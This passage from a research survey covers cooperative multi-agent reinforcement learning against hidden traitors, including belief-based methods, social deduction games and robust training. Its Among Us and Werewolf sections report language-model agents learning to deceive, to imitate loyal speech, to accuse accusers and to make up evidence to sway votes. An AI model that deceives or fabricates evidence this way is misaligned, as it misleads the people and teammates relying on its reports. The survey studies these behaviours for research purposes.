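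The comparison with EAR-MAPPO may not isolate the value of the belief. The published settings list a feed-forward policy network for all the MAPPO variants and a recurrent network only for the belief. If the policies had no other memory, EAR-MAPPO lacked both a belief and any record of earlier steps. An ex ante team with a recurrent policy would be a fairer comparison, since that policy could learn to use evidence from earlier steps without a separate belief network.

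Li, Guo and colleagues also averaged the reward over a wider set of disturbances: adaptive attackers, a teammate acting at random, noisy observations, and attackers transferred from other teams. EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.81 per cent in the matrix game, 5.88 per cent in foraging and 25.45 per cent in StarCraft. These averages include tests with no traitor, so they don't measure how much the belief helps against betrayal. Some deterministic teams also scored well in the matrix game by luck, because their fixed pattern suited a fixed attack.

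The adaptive attackers are the best evidence on imitation, because they could have learned to behave loyally until the belief network rated them as loyal. The high scores suggest that imitation helped them little in these tasks or that they didn't learn to do it. In the marine battle, imitation works against the traitor's goal, because a traitor that fights convincingly gives its team a fourth marine.

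### From two types to several degrees of harm

EIR-MAPPO recognises only loyal members and traitors that do as much harm as possible. Kazari and Dán argue that a team trained this way can overfit to one adversary and respond badly to a teammate that is merely broken or pursues some other goal. Their method, BATPAL, divides adversarial behaviour by severity. It first trains an ordinary team as a reference and measures how much an adversary $\rho$ lowers that team's reward:

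$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V^{\rho}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's reward without an adversary, $V_{\min}$ is its reward with the worst adversary, and $V^{\rho}$ is its reward with adversary $\rho$. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, Kazari and Dán use $V_{\max} = 15.3$ and $V_{\min} = 4$, so an adversary that reduces the reward to 10 has a severity of 0.47. If severity is divided into four equal levels, this adversary is in the second. Each agent's belief then covers the traitor's identity and level, so a team of five has 21 possibilities, including the case with no traitor.

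For each level, BATPAL trains the adversary that does the most harm to the current team while its severity against the reference team stays within that level's limits $l$ and $u$:

$$\min_\rho\ V^{\rho}_{\text{current}}-\lambda\log\left(V^{\rho}_{\text{ref}}-l\right)-\lambda\log\left(u-V^{\rho}_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The limits here are expressed as rewards, so BATPAL has to run each adversary with both teams. The logarithms make the penalty rise steeply as the adversary approaches either limit, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The current team trains on all the levels, using a recurrent belief network much like EIR-MAPPO's.

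The table shows win rates in per cent on 2s3z. Three of the attackers were new to all the methods. One of these only tries to lower the team's reward, while the other two also learn to behave normally. The last column is for a team that trained against that attacker and knew its type.

| Attacker | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 0 | 20 | 38 | 65 |
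| New, makes no effort to hide | 0 | 35 | 72 | 75 |
| New, hides somewhat | 10 | 27 | 52 | 83 |
| New, hides more | 38 | 56 | 71 | 90 |

In the first row, EIR-MAPPO is 45 points below True Type, the team that was given the attacker's identity. EIR-MAPPO had matched True Type in the smaller marine battle, so inferring loyalty may be much harder in a larger and more varied team.

The new attackers also show the trade-off in imitation. Hiding made them less harmful to plain MAPPO, which has no mechanism for detecting traitors. Against the two teams with beliefs, they did the most damage when they hid somewhat, rather than not at all or more heavily. The same pattern appeared on the ten-unit map MMM, but not in foraging.

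Removing the belief from BATPAL reduced its win rate on 2s3z from 72 to 33 per cent against the attacker that makes no effort to hide. Supplying the true type instead gave only 34 per cent, although True Type performed well in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments. Kazari and Dán explain that the true type gives only the severity level of an unfamiliar attacker, not how it behaves. The learned belief depends on the teammate's actual behaviour, so it can carry more useful information. BATPAL also did better with more severity levels, winning 16 per cent of battles against the same attacker with three levels, 72 per cent with four and 79 per cent with five.

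The number of possible types grows quickly when a team can have several traitors at once. A team of ten, for example, has 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained BATPAL for three traitors on MMM by treating each group as one compound adversary. With two traitors that made no effort to hide, BATPAL won 32 per cent of battles and RAP won 24 per cent, but neither method won any with three.

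### When the prior is unreliable

All these methods need a prior, but an intelligent attacker may influence how often traitors appear. In the earlier example, relying on the prior of 0.1 is a mistake if more than three teammates in ten are traitors. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) considers an opponent that knows the hidden types and may control their distribution. One response is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between the agent's payoff and the best it could have got had it known the type.

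In the example without the observation, relying on a traitor causes a regret of 14, and acting alone beside a loyal teammate causes a regret of 6. The agent minimizes its largest expected regret, at 4.2, by relying on its teammate with probability 0.3. But if the prior of 0.1 is correct, this policy earns 5.2 on average, compared with 8 for an agent that trusts the prior. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* also criticizes pure minimax regret for ignoring how rare a difficult type may be, and proposes a compromise that keeps some of the information in the prior.

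An attacker can also try to change its teammates' beliefs about who is loyal. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains agents in hidden-role games such as Avalon to consider how their actions will change what others believe about them. Such an agent can learn to obscure its role from opponents and make it easier for partners to recognise, which gives loyal members a way to earn trust instead of waiting for others to infer their loyalty.

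## Social deduction games as tests of cooperation with a hidden traitor

Avalon is a social deduction game, a kind of party game in which a loyal majority has to cooperate without knowing who is loyal. A few traitors know which side everyone is on, and they benefit from acting loyal until betraying the group helps them more.

These games isolate the harm that comes from not knowing whom to trust. In a StarCraft battle, a traitor also leaves its team one fighter short, so the team does worse even if it identifies the traitor at once. In the simplest five-player version of Avalon, three loyal players who knew the two traitors could win every time. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (*Hidden-Role Games*, 2023) calculated that when the roles are hidden, the loyal players can guarantee themselves only a 30 per cent chance of winning.

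The table shows the four games as the main studies played them.

| Game | Loyal players | Traitors | How the loyal side wins | How traitors do harm | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | 3 | 2 | Three successful missions | Secretly failing missions | Votes only |
| Hidden Agenda | 4 | 1 | Delivering fuel or voting out the traitor | Freezing players | Votes only |
| Werewolf | 5 | 2 | Voting out both traitors | Killing a player each night | Free conversation |
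| Among Us | 4 | 1 | Finishing tasks or voting out the traitor | Killing players unseen | Free conversation |

### What hiding the roles costs

Avalon lasts up to five rounds. In each round, a leader proposes two or three players for a mission and everyone votes on the proposal. The players on an approved mission then secretly choose success or failure. Loyal players must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many players chose failure, but not which ones. The loyal side wins after three successful missions, and the traitors win after three failed ones.

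In a game with five players and two traitors, the loyal players could guess one of the ten possible pairs of traitors at the start and play as if the guess were right, which would win at least one game in ten. Carminati and colleagues prove that in some of these games, no strategy does better. In Avalon, the loyal side can win three times as often because votes and missions provide evidence of who the traitors are.

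Most groups add two special roles. Merlin is a loyal player who knows who the traitors are, and the Assassin is a traitor who gets one guess at Merlin's identity if the loyal side completes three missions. If the guess is correct, the traitors win. Merlin therefore has to share information without revealing its source. With these roles, the loyal side's guaranteed win rate rises to two-thirds. No strategy could do better, because an Assassin who picks one of the three loyal players at random is right a third of the time. If one traitor is hidden from Merlin, the guaranteed win rate falls to 41 per cent.

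These figures assume that any two players can exchange private messages and that the loyal side uses them perfectly. Unlike ordinary conversation, the optimal strategy relies on cryptographic protocols, which let the players compute a joint plan without revealing their private information to one another.

The calculation also assumes that the traitors know the loyal side's strategy. Carminati and colleagues show that the game becomes trivial if the traitors have to commit to a strategy first. The loyal players could then agree on a long random password, announce it at the start, and identify anyone who doesn't know it as a traitor. A team trained against fixed traitors can learn a similar trick, so its win rate may be a poor measure of how well it detects deception.

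### Ten possible pairs of traitors

Call the five players A, B, C, D and E. The two traitors could be any of ten pairs: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. Suppose A, B and C go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a traitor, which rules out only DE, so nine pairs remain.

A loyal player also knows their own side, which leaves six pairs before the mission. The failure tells some players more than others.

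| Pairs still possible | Outside observer | A, if loyal | D, if loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| After one vote for failure | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| After two votes for failure | 3 | 1 | 3 |

D can deduce nothing new from one vote for failure, because D already knew that D and E could not both be traitors. If there are two votes for failure, A can deduce exactly who the traitors are. A successful mission rules out no pair, since a traitor may vote for success to look loyal.

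To learn more, players need to make assumptions about how traitors behave. If traitors always sabotage their missions, a single vote for failure means that exactly one traitor went. To an outside observer, A, B and C then each have a 1/3 probability of being a traitor, while D and E, who stayed behind, each have a 1/2 probability. If two traitors on the same mission always arrange for only one of them to vote for failure, all nine pairs remain equally likely. The probability is then 4/9 each for A, B and C, and 1/3 each for D and E. The same vote can therefore make either group more suspect, depending on the traitors' strategy.

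### DeepRole: planning with a belief over every role

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built an Avalon agent, DeepRole, that combines both kinds of inference. It keeps a probability for each of 60 role assignments: ten pairs of traitors, times three possible Merlins, times two possible Assassins. After the public history $h$, the probability of assignment $\rho$ is

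$$b(\rho\mid h)\ \propto\ b(\rho)\;\mathbb{1}[\rho\text{ is consistent with }h]\;\prod_{i}\pi_i(h,\rho)$$

Here $b(\rho)$ is the prior, 1/60 for each assignment, and $\pi_i(h,\rho)$ is the probability that player $i$ would have taken its actions in the history $h$, given its role. The middle term is 0 for impossible assignments and 1 otherwise. In the example above, it removes the six assignments in which D and E are the traitors. DeepRole needs this term because it calculates each player's probability separately, and could otherwise treat everyone on a failed mission as having voted for success.

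DeepRole chooses its actions by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that earlier researchers had used to build strong poker programs. The program repeatedly plays through the possible continuations of the game. For each situation $I$ that a player can recognise and each action $a$, it adds up how much better that action would have done than the current strategy:

$$R^{t}(I,a)=\max\left(0,\;R^{t-1}(I,a)+v^{t}(I,a)-v^{t}(I)\right)$$

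where $v^t(I,a)$ is the value of taking the action and $v^t(I)$ is the value of following the current strategy. The next strategy chooses actions in proportion to these regrets. If approving a mission has a regret of 3 and rejecting it has a regret of 1, the player approves with probability 0.75. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to an equilibrium, but there is no such guarantee for five players.

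Five-player Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ situations that players can tell apart, so DeepRole cannot plan to the end of the game. It estimates the value of later positions with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of unfinished score and proposal attempt. Each network takes the current leader and the probabilities of the 60 possible role assignments as input, and estimates the loyal side's chance of winning under each assignment. Training starts with the last stage of the game and works backwards, so that networks already trained can supply values for earlier stages.

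DeepRole then played 2,189 games with people on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. The people knew which players were programs and could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The table compares win rates when either DeepRole or a person joins a group of four, in per cent with standard errors.

| Role of the fifth player | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Person joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four people | Person joins four people |
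|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 25.6 ± 1.5 | 51.4 ± 8.2 | 40.3 ± 1.5 |
| Traitor | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 57.8 ± 2.0 | 67.4 ± 7.1 | 59.7 ± 1.9 |
| Overall | 46.9 ± 0.6 | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 60.0 ± 5.5 | 48.1 ± 1.2 |

Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole is better than people both as a teammate and as an opponent. The evidence is strong in groups of DeepRoles but weaker in groups of people, where DeepRole played only 80 games. It was a traitor in 43 of those games, rather than the expected 32, and traitors win more often. With the usual mix of roles, its win rate would be about 58 per cent. That is still ten points higher than a person's, but the standard error is about six points.

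When all five players were DeepRoles, the loyal side won 34.4 per cent of games, about half the rate that optimal play with private messages guarantees. Imperfect planning may explain some of the gap, but it probably also matters that DeepRole sends no messages, so Merlin can pass on information only through proposals and votes.

### Hidden Agenda: watching and voting without words

Avalon's players choose from short lists of moves, whereas players in *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) have to gather evidence while doing a physical task. The game puts four loyal agents and one traitor in a two-dimensional spaceship, where each agent sees only its surroundings. The loyal agents carry fuel cells from the corners to the centre, and the traitor has a short-range beam that can freeze anyone for the rest of the game. A vote starts when an active player outside the beam's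 range sees the traitor freeze someone, or after 200 steps without a vote. It lasts 25 steps, during which agents can see one another's votes and change their own. An agent with at least half of the final votes goes to jail.

The agents are recurrent actor-critic networks. During training, the critic also receives every player's true role and distance. The network is also trained to predict the roles from its memory of past observations, much like EIR-MAPPO's belief network. The policy doesn't receive this prediction as an input, so the extra loss only encourages the memory to retain evidence about who the traitor is.

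Kopparapu and colleagues trained the agents ten times, for a billion steps each. In five runs, the traitor came to dominate by freezing players. The loyal side won mostly by voting in three runs and mostly by delivering fuel in the other two. Without the additions, the traitor dominated all ten runs. In the runs that the loyal side eventually dominated, its agents had learned early in training to predict roles. Once one side was winning quickly, the other got too little practice to learn a counter-strategy.

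In a run that the loyal agents won by delivering fuel, they worked in two pairs. Partners stayed close and usually voted the same way, although they were not directly rewarded for this. Pairing gives some protection because a traitor that freezes one partner reveals itself to the other.

A hidden traitor can get the team to remove a loyal member. In one recorded game, the traitor fired at a loyal agent and missed. The others couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed the loyal one. The traitor then fired at a second agent and missed again. That agent voted against the traitor at almost every step until a majority agreed.

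Kopparapu and colleagues always trained the same five agents together, with the same one as the traitor. They didn't test the successful loyal teams against an adaptive attacker.

### Werewolf: choosing among a language model's proposals

In Werewolf, most of the evidence is what players say. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player version with two traitors, the Werewolves. Each night, the Werewolves choose someone to kill, a loyal Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and a loyal Doctor protects one player. By day, the survivors talk and can vote someone out. The Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

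Language models can talk convincingly but are poor at acting unpredictably. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors, it correctly explained in all 100 games that it should choose at random, but chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a model playing the traitors tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit by protecting that player.

Their agent therefore separates proposing an action from choosing it:

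1. A language model sorts what has happened into facts, possible truths and possible deceptions. It guesses each player's role and rates each player's reliability from 1 to 10.
2. The model proposes several different actions or statements.
3. A small network trained by reinforcement learning assigns probabilities to the proposals and picks one.

The small network trained against earlier versions of itself and language-model agents with fixed styles of play. The trained agent chose its first victim almost at random. As the Doctor on the first night, when it had no information about the other players, it protected itself 94 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the language model alone.

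Against the full agent, a version in which the language model picked the action won 23 per cent of games on the loyal side, compared with 30 per cent for the full agent. Without the analysis of roles or the choice between several proposals, the rate fell to 16 per cent. Replacing the population with self-play reduced the rate from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference about the size of the reported errors.

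With six people, the agent won 52 per cent of games overall, the same as a person in its place. On the loyal side, the agent won 36 per cent and the person 38 per cent. The test shows that the agent can cope with unfamiliar people. It does not show whether the agent can pass for a person, because the players knew which participant it was.

### Among Us: rewarding messages that change beliefs

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself. In their version of Among Us, four loyal agents and one traitor move between rooms on a small grid. The loyal agents carry out tasks and can't see their surroundings while doing so. The traitor kills them one at a time. When an agent reports a body, every survivor speaks twice and then votes.

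A win or loss at the end gives little information about which message helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. The first teaches agents to listen. Before the discussion and after every message, each loyal agent gives its probability for every suspect, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau^i_t)$$

where $q$ is the true traitor and $\tau^i_t$ is everything agent $i$ has seen and heard. The second signal teaches agents to speak. It rewards a loyal speaker for the change in the total probability that the surviving loyal agents assign to the true traitor:

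$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau^k_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of surviving loyal agents and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If the probabilities that three agents assign to the real traitor rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after a message, the speaker receives a reward of 0.5. A message that repeats what everyone already believes receives no reward. The traitor receives the opposite reward, so it learns to direct suspicion at other agents.

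Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20 per cent of its games on the loyal side, as did an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Training on wins and completed tasks raised the rate considerably, but the agents remained poor at identifying the traitor. Adding rewards for listening and speaking then doubled the win rate, and most of this gain came from learning to listen.

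Sarkar and colleagues then trained new traitors against the loyal agents, and new loyal agents against those traitors, over several rounds. The loyal side's win rate against traitors trained to beat it settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the random seed. This is a stronger test than facing an untrained traitor, although the traitors used the same small model and training method as the loyal agents. The traitors learned to copy the way loyal agents spoke and to accuse their accusers, and agents that hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

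Early attempts also produced the password trick in practice. When all the loyal agents trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke. In other runs, they all waited in the first room and voted out whoever left. These teams won nearly every game until the traitor learned the convention. Keeping one loyal agent frozen during training prevented such conventions, because that agent couldn't adopt a new one.

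Another weakness of the speaking reward is that it depends only on whether listeners move towards the right answer. An invented sighting of the true traitor earns as much as a real one if it is equally convincing, and the loyal agents often made up evidence. In a team that has to keep working together, this could make honest reports less credible.

### Results from 2026

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, confirmed that winning is a poor training signal on its own. When they rewarded one agent only for whether its side won, its win rate in Werewolf reached 88 per cent and then fell to 38 per cent. In Avalon, the Assassin was the only role that improved steadily, probably because its result often depends on a single inference about who Merlin is. It learned to give short, agreeable answers during the missions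 and save its effort for the final guess.

They then trained all the loyal players together, rewarding them for identifying roles and for getting others to vote as intended. In nine-player Werewolf, the loyal side's win rate rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. In 100 games against each of nine other language models playing the Werewolves, it won between 72 and 96 per cent.

One policy controlled all the loyal players, and none of these Werewolves had trained against it. The loyal players could therefore have recognised one another by shared habits, as Sarkar and colleagues' silent agents did. Training a Werewolf against the finished policy, or replacing one loyal player with an unfamiliar one, would help to rule this out.

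Untrained traitors may also be easy opponents. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language-model agents. The traitors mostly gave vague answers rather than outright lies, and their deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

Playing the loyal side can still be harder than playing the traitor. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 paper on agents that build up reusable skills, an agent trained for Avalon won 27 per cent of games on the loyal side and 64 per cent as a traitor against GPT-5.4. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difficulty with sharing secret knowledge, using 31,472 games of eight-player Werewolf between models available in February 2026 to estimate each model's skill in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5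 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lowered their side's chances when they played the Seer, a role that requires convincing the others that its information is real when a Werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

### How much carries over to other teams

The most transferable lesson is that agents learned more when training included an additional signal based on the true roles, which the simulator records. This held both in the spaceship game *Hidden Agenda* and in conversation. EIR-MAPPO uses the same kind of signal in StarCraft, so the approach doesn't depend on the rules of a party game.

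The deductions transfer less well because they depend on those rules. Avalon's players know that there are exactly two traitors, which leaves ten possible pairs. A team of five robots that might contain any number of traitors, including none, has 32 possible combinations of loyal members and traitors. In Avalon, a failed mission also proves that a traitor took part, whereas a loyal robot can fail by accident. Suppose that nine robot teams in ten have no traitors and the rest have two, who always sabotage their missions. If each loyal member has a 5 per cent chance of an accidental failure, there is only a 42 per cent chance that a team has traitors after a three-member mission fails.

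The games also let loyal players exclude a suspected traitor by leaving the suspect off a mission or voting them out. Many teams can't do this. Marines in a StarCraft battle, for example, have to keep fighting beside a suspected traitor, so even a correct suspicion may be of limited use.

Players in Werewolf judge one another mainly by what they say, but a robot's teammates may have to judge it by its movements alone. *Hidden Agenda* is closer to that situation. *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where agents see a three-dimensional world and can deceive one another through both speech and actions.

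Finally, a traitor in these games has a known, fixed goal, so players can ask who would benefit from an action. A broken teammate has no goal, and a compromised one may have a goal that nobody has considered. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who wins by getting voted out, so suspicious behaviour may come from a player who wants to look guilty. The Jester won more often than either of the other sides in four of six test conditions, although each condition had only ten games.

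## Robust training without an attacker

Training with traitors takes extra time, and a team may learn to counter only the traitors it trained with. Some researchers therefore train only loyal teams and limit how strongly each agent's policy responds to its observations. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* presents MIR3, a method of this kind designed to protect against hostile teammates.

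### The information penalty

MIR3 subtracts a penalty from the team's reward at every step:

$$r_t-\lambda\sum_i I(h^i_t;a^i_t)$$

Here $I(h^i_t;a^i_t)$ is the mutual information between agent $i$'s history and its action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a marine sees its ally advance in half of its histories and retreat in the other half. The mutual information is 0.69 if the marine always copies the ally, 0.37 if it does so nine times in ten, and zero if it advances whatever the ally does.

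The exact value is intractable in real tasks, so MIR3 uses an estimator called CLUB. A network learns the probability $q(a\mid h)$ of an action given a history, and the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)}\left[\log q(a\mid h)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\log q(a\mid h)\right]$$

The first term pairs each history with the action that followed it, and the second pairs histories with actions from unrelated steps. If the network is accurate, the result is an upper bound, but it can be far too high. For the marine that copies its ally nine times in ten, the bound is 0.88, while the true value is 0.37. At 99 times in a hundred, the bound is 2.25 and the true value is 0.64. The bound keeps growing as the policy becomes more deterministic.

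The rest of training is unchanged. The team plays without an attacker, the estimator learns from the recorded steps, and the critic and policies learn from the reduced rewards. MIR3 can therefore use either MADDPG or QMIX.

### When reacting less helps

In the rendezvous task, ten robots have to gather in one place. Every robot eventually arrived in training, so robots trained with MADDPG learned to form a tight group and wait for the rest. An adversary that stayed away could keep them waiting forever. In simulation, robots trained with MIR3 chased the adversary instead, although no robot had run away in training. The researchers attribute this to MIR3's penalty, which they say removes habits the task doesn't require, such as waiting for a latecomer.

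But teamwork often requires agents to react to one another, and the penalty applies to useful reactions too. Suppose a speaker names one of three landmarks, and a listener earns 1 for reaching the right one. If the listener trains with an honest speaker, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty follows the speaker with probability

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+2}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other two landmarks at random. The table shows how often it reaches the right landmark.

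| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Honest speaker | Speaker that always lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 11% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% |

A stronger penalty improves the worst case, but it raises the average only if more than two-thirds of speakers are liars. With repeated messages, an agent that used them to judge whether the speaker is a liar could do better in both columns.

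Tests on StarCraft may understate this loss in performance. Ellis, Cook and colleagues showed that the original StarCraft benchmark, SMAC, has too little randomness and hidden information to require complex policies that respond to observations. Penalizing responses to observations should therefore hurt performance less there than in a task where agents depend on one another's signals.

### What the lower bound says

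The MIR3 paper presents the penalised reward as a lower bound on robustness across all threat scenarios. Robustness here is the loyal team's reward plus the worst-case reward averaged over every possible group of traitors, with a bonus for random play. The proof has three main steps, each with a condition.

1. It assumes that loyal agents choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$ and traitors with probability proportional to $e^{-Q}$. If a loyal agent's probabilities for three actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a traitor's are about 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61. A true worst-case traitor would take the most harmful action every time.
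2. It assumes that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible groups of traitors. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose.
3. It drops the reward earned under attack, which is valid only if that reward can't be negative.

The third step greatly weakens the result. Suppose two teams each earn 20 with loyal members and have the same mutual information, but one earns 15 under attack and the other earns nothing. The bound is the same for both, so it doesn't guarantee any particular reward with a traitor present. The case for MIR3 therefore rests on its experiments.

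### How MIR3 performed

The experiments covered six StarCraft maps and the rendezvous task, with five random seeds. An adaptive attacker trained against each team after the team had finished training, and it controlled each member in turn. One attacker-controlled member made the standard maps unwinnable, so the researchers gave the teams extra units, for example four marines against three or nine against eight.

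MIR3 was more robust than M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and RoM-Q on all six maps, and also when two of five marines were traitors. In recorded battles with four marines, agents trained with plain MADDPG followed the traitor forward without shooting and died. The robust teams, including MIR3's, mostly ignored the traitor, but only MIR3's marines still focused their fire on the same enemy. With nine marines, even MIR3's team sometimes failed to do this.

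Teams trained with QMIX generally did worse under attack than those trained with MADDPG. The researchers suspect the cause is QMIX's assumption that raising any member's value never lowers the team's value, which is unsuitable when one member is hostile.

In a two-metre-square arena with ten physical robots, MIR3 earned 14.29 per cent more reward than the best baseline. Its robots gathered without being drawn away, but they didn't show the chasing behaviour seen in simulation.

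The penalty has to be weak. With four marines and MADDPG, values of $\lambda$ up to 0.0005 improved robustness with no reported loss for loyal teams, but higher values caused performance to collapse with and without a traitor. This threshold is surprisingly low. A marine in this battle has nine actions, so the true mutual information for each marine is at most $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and the penalty for the whole team at $\lambda=0.0005$ should be at most 0.0044 per step. CLUB's overestimates for nearly deterministic policies may explain why such a small weight has such a large effect.

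The comparison may also favour MIR3 somewhat, because the researchers used a different $\lambda$ for each combination of task and algorithm but kept ERNIE's perturbation size fixed and used a single search step throughout.

### ERNIE and smooth policies

ERNIE, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, limits how much an agent's behaviour changes when its observation changes slightly. A policy has smoothness constant $L$ if

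$$\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\rVert_1\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

for all pairs of states. A marine that always attacks an enemy at distance 5.99 and always retreats from one at 6.01 has a very large $L$, because a tiny sensor error can reverse its behaviour. ERNIE adds a penalty for such jumps to each agent's training loss:

$$R(o)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}D\left(\pi(o+\delta),\pi(o)\right)$$

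Here $\delta$ is a change to the observation $o$, $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size, and $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. ERNIE approximates the worst $\delta$ with a few gradient steps. It therefore searches for harmful inputs, but it doesn't train an attacker policy or have the team play episodes under attack.

Simply alternating between this search and policy updates made training unstable. ERNIE instead treats $\delta$ as a function of the policy's parameters, so each update accounts for how the worst perturbation will change in response.

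If every observation error is at most $\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the errors change the policy's value by at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is useful only for very smooth policies. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L\varepsilon=0.01$, it allows a change of 200, which is the largest possible. To limit the change to 10, $L\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.0005.

This guarantee doesn't cover a traitor, because a traitor changes the state itself. When a marine deserts, its teammates may see exactly what happened, and the change can be much larger than any sensor error.

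An extension, ERNIE-A, deals with teammates' actions more directly. It penalises the critic when changing the actions of up to $K$ members changes the estimated team value:

$$R^A(s,\mathbf a)=\max_{D(\mathbf a,\mathbf a')\le K}\left(Q(s,\mathbf a)-Q(s,\mathbf a')\right)^2$$

In this formula, $D$ counts the members whose actions differ. However, such changes in value are often real. In the climbing game, one partner's switch can lower the pair's payoff by 41 points, and the penalty pushes the critic's estimate of that difference too low. The search also includes the agent's own action, so a very strong penalty would make the critic assign every joint action the same value, leaving the team nothing to learn.

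The researchers tested ERNIE-A on four traffic lights. An adversary changed the action of one randomly chosen light 3 or 5 per cent of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the baselines. An adversary that controlled one light throughout would be a much harder test.

Most of ERNIE's other tests changed the environment. With the actor-critic algorithm COMA, ERNIE improved the traffic reward from −108 to −86 under mild observation noise, and from −108 to −92 when cars drove at a different speed. The researchers also copied the four trained controllers across a six-by-six grid of lights. On that grid, ERNIE improved the reward from −321 to −153 with a Q-learning method, but slightly worsened it with COMA, from −331 to −337.

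*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports an outside test of ERNIE using attackers that override team members' actions. With VDN, ERNIE's average win rate over six StarCraft maps ranged from 76.6 to 97.5 per cent, depending on the test setting. On single maps it fell as low as 62 per cent.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also address altered observations in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, but they do train an attacker. One part of the attacker learns to lower the team's reward while keeping its choices as random as possible, and a second part produces observations that push the agents towards those choices. The randomness is meant to stop the team from overfitting to one pattern of attack. They tested the method against disturbed observations, not hostile teammates.

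### Planning for the worst environment

Distributionally robust methods plan for the worst of a set of probability models. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, apply this idea to VDN, QMIX and a related method, QTRAN. Their set contains models of how the environment may respond to the team's joint action. In one version, it consists of all models of the form

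$$P=(1-\rho)P^0+\rho\,\nu$$

where $P^0$ is the training environment and $\nu$ may be any distribution over what happens next. The other version allows any model within a fixed distance of $P^0$.

The agents must still choose their actions separately, and if each plans for the worst on its own, their joint choice can be poor. Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents and two possible environments.

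| Joint action | Team value in A | Team value in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first agent's individual values for actions 1 and 2 are 0 and 0.3 in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 in B. Its worst cases are 0 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so it plays action 2. The second agent's values are 0.7 and 0.4 in A, and 0.5 and 0.6 in B. Its worst cases are 0.5 and 0.4, so it plays action 1. Together they are guaranteed only 0.6, although a different pair of actions would guarantee 0.7.

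The remedy is for all agents to use values from one shared worst-case model. This model must be the worst for every joint action, and neither A nor B is. The theory therefore assumes that the set also contains mixtures, such as a model that follows B after the joint action 2, 1 and A otherwise. The last column shows the team values for this mixture. Individual values of 0.2 and 0.1 for the first agent, and 0.7 and 0.4 for the second, then lead both to play 1.

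For VDN and QMIX, the proof also assumes that the method can represent the team values of every model in the set. That assumption fails for this mixture because the second agent's better action depends on what the first one does, a pattern that neither method could represent in the climbing game.

In the $\rho$ version, the training target turns out to be very simple:

$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,Q(\mathbf h',\bar{\mathbf a}')$$

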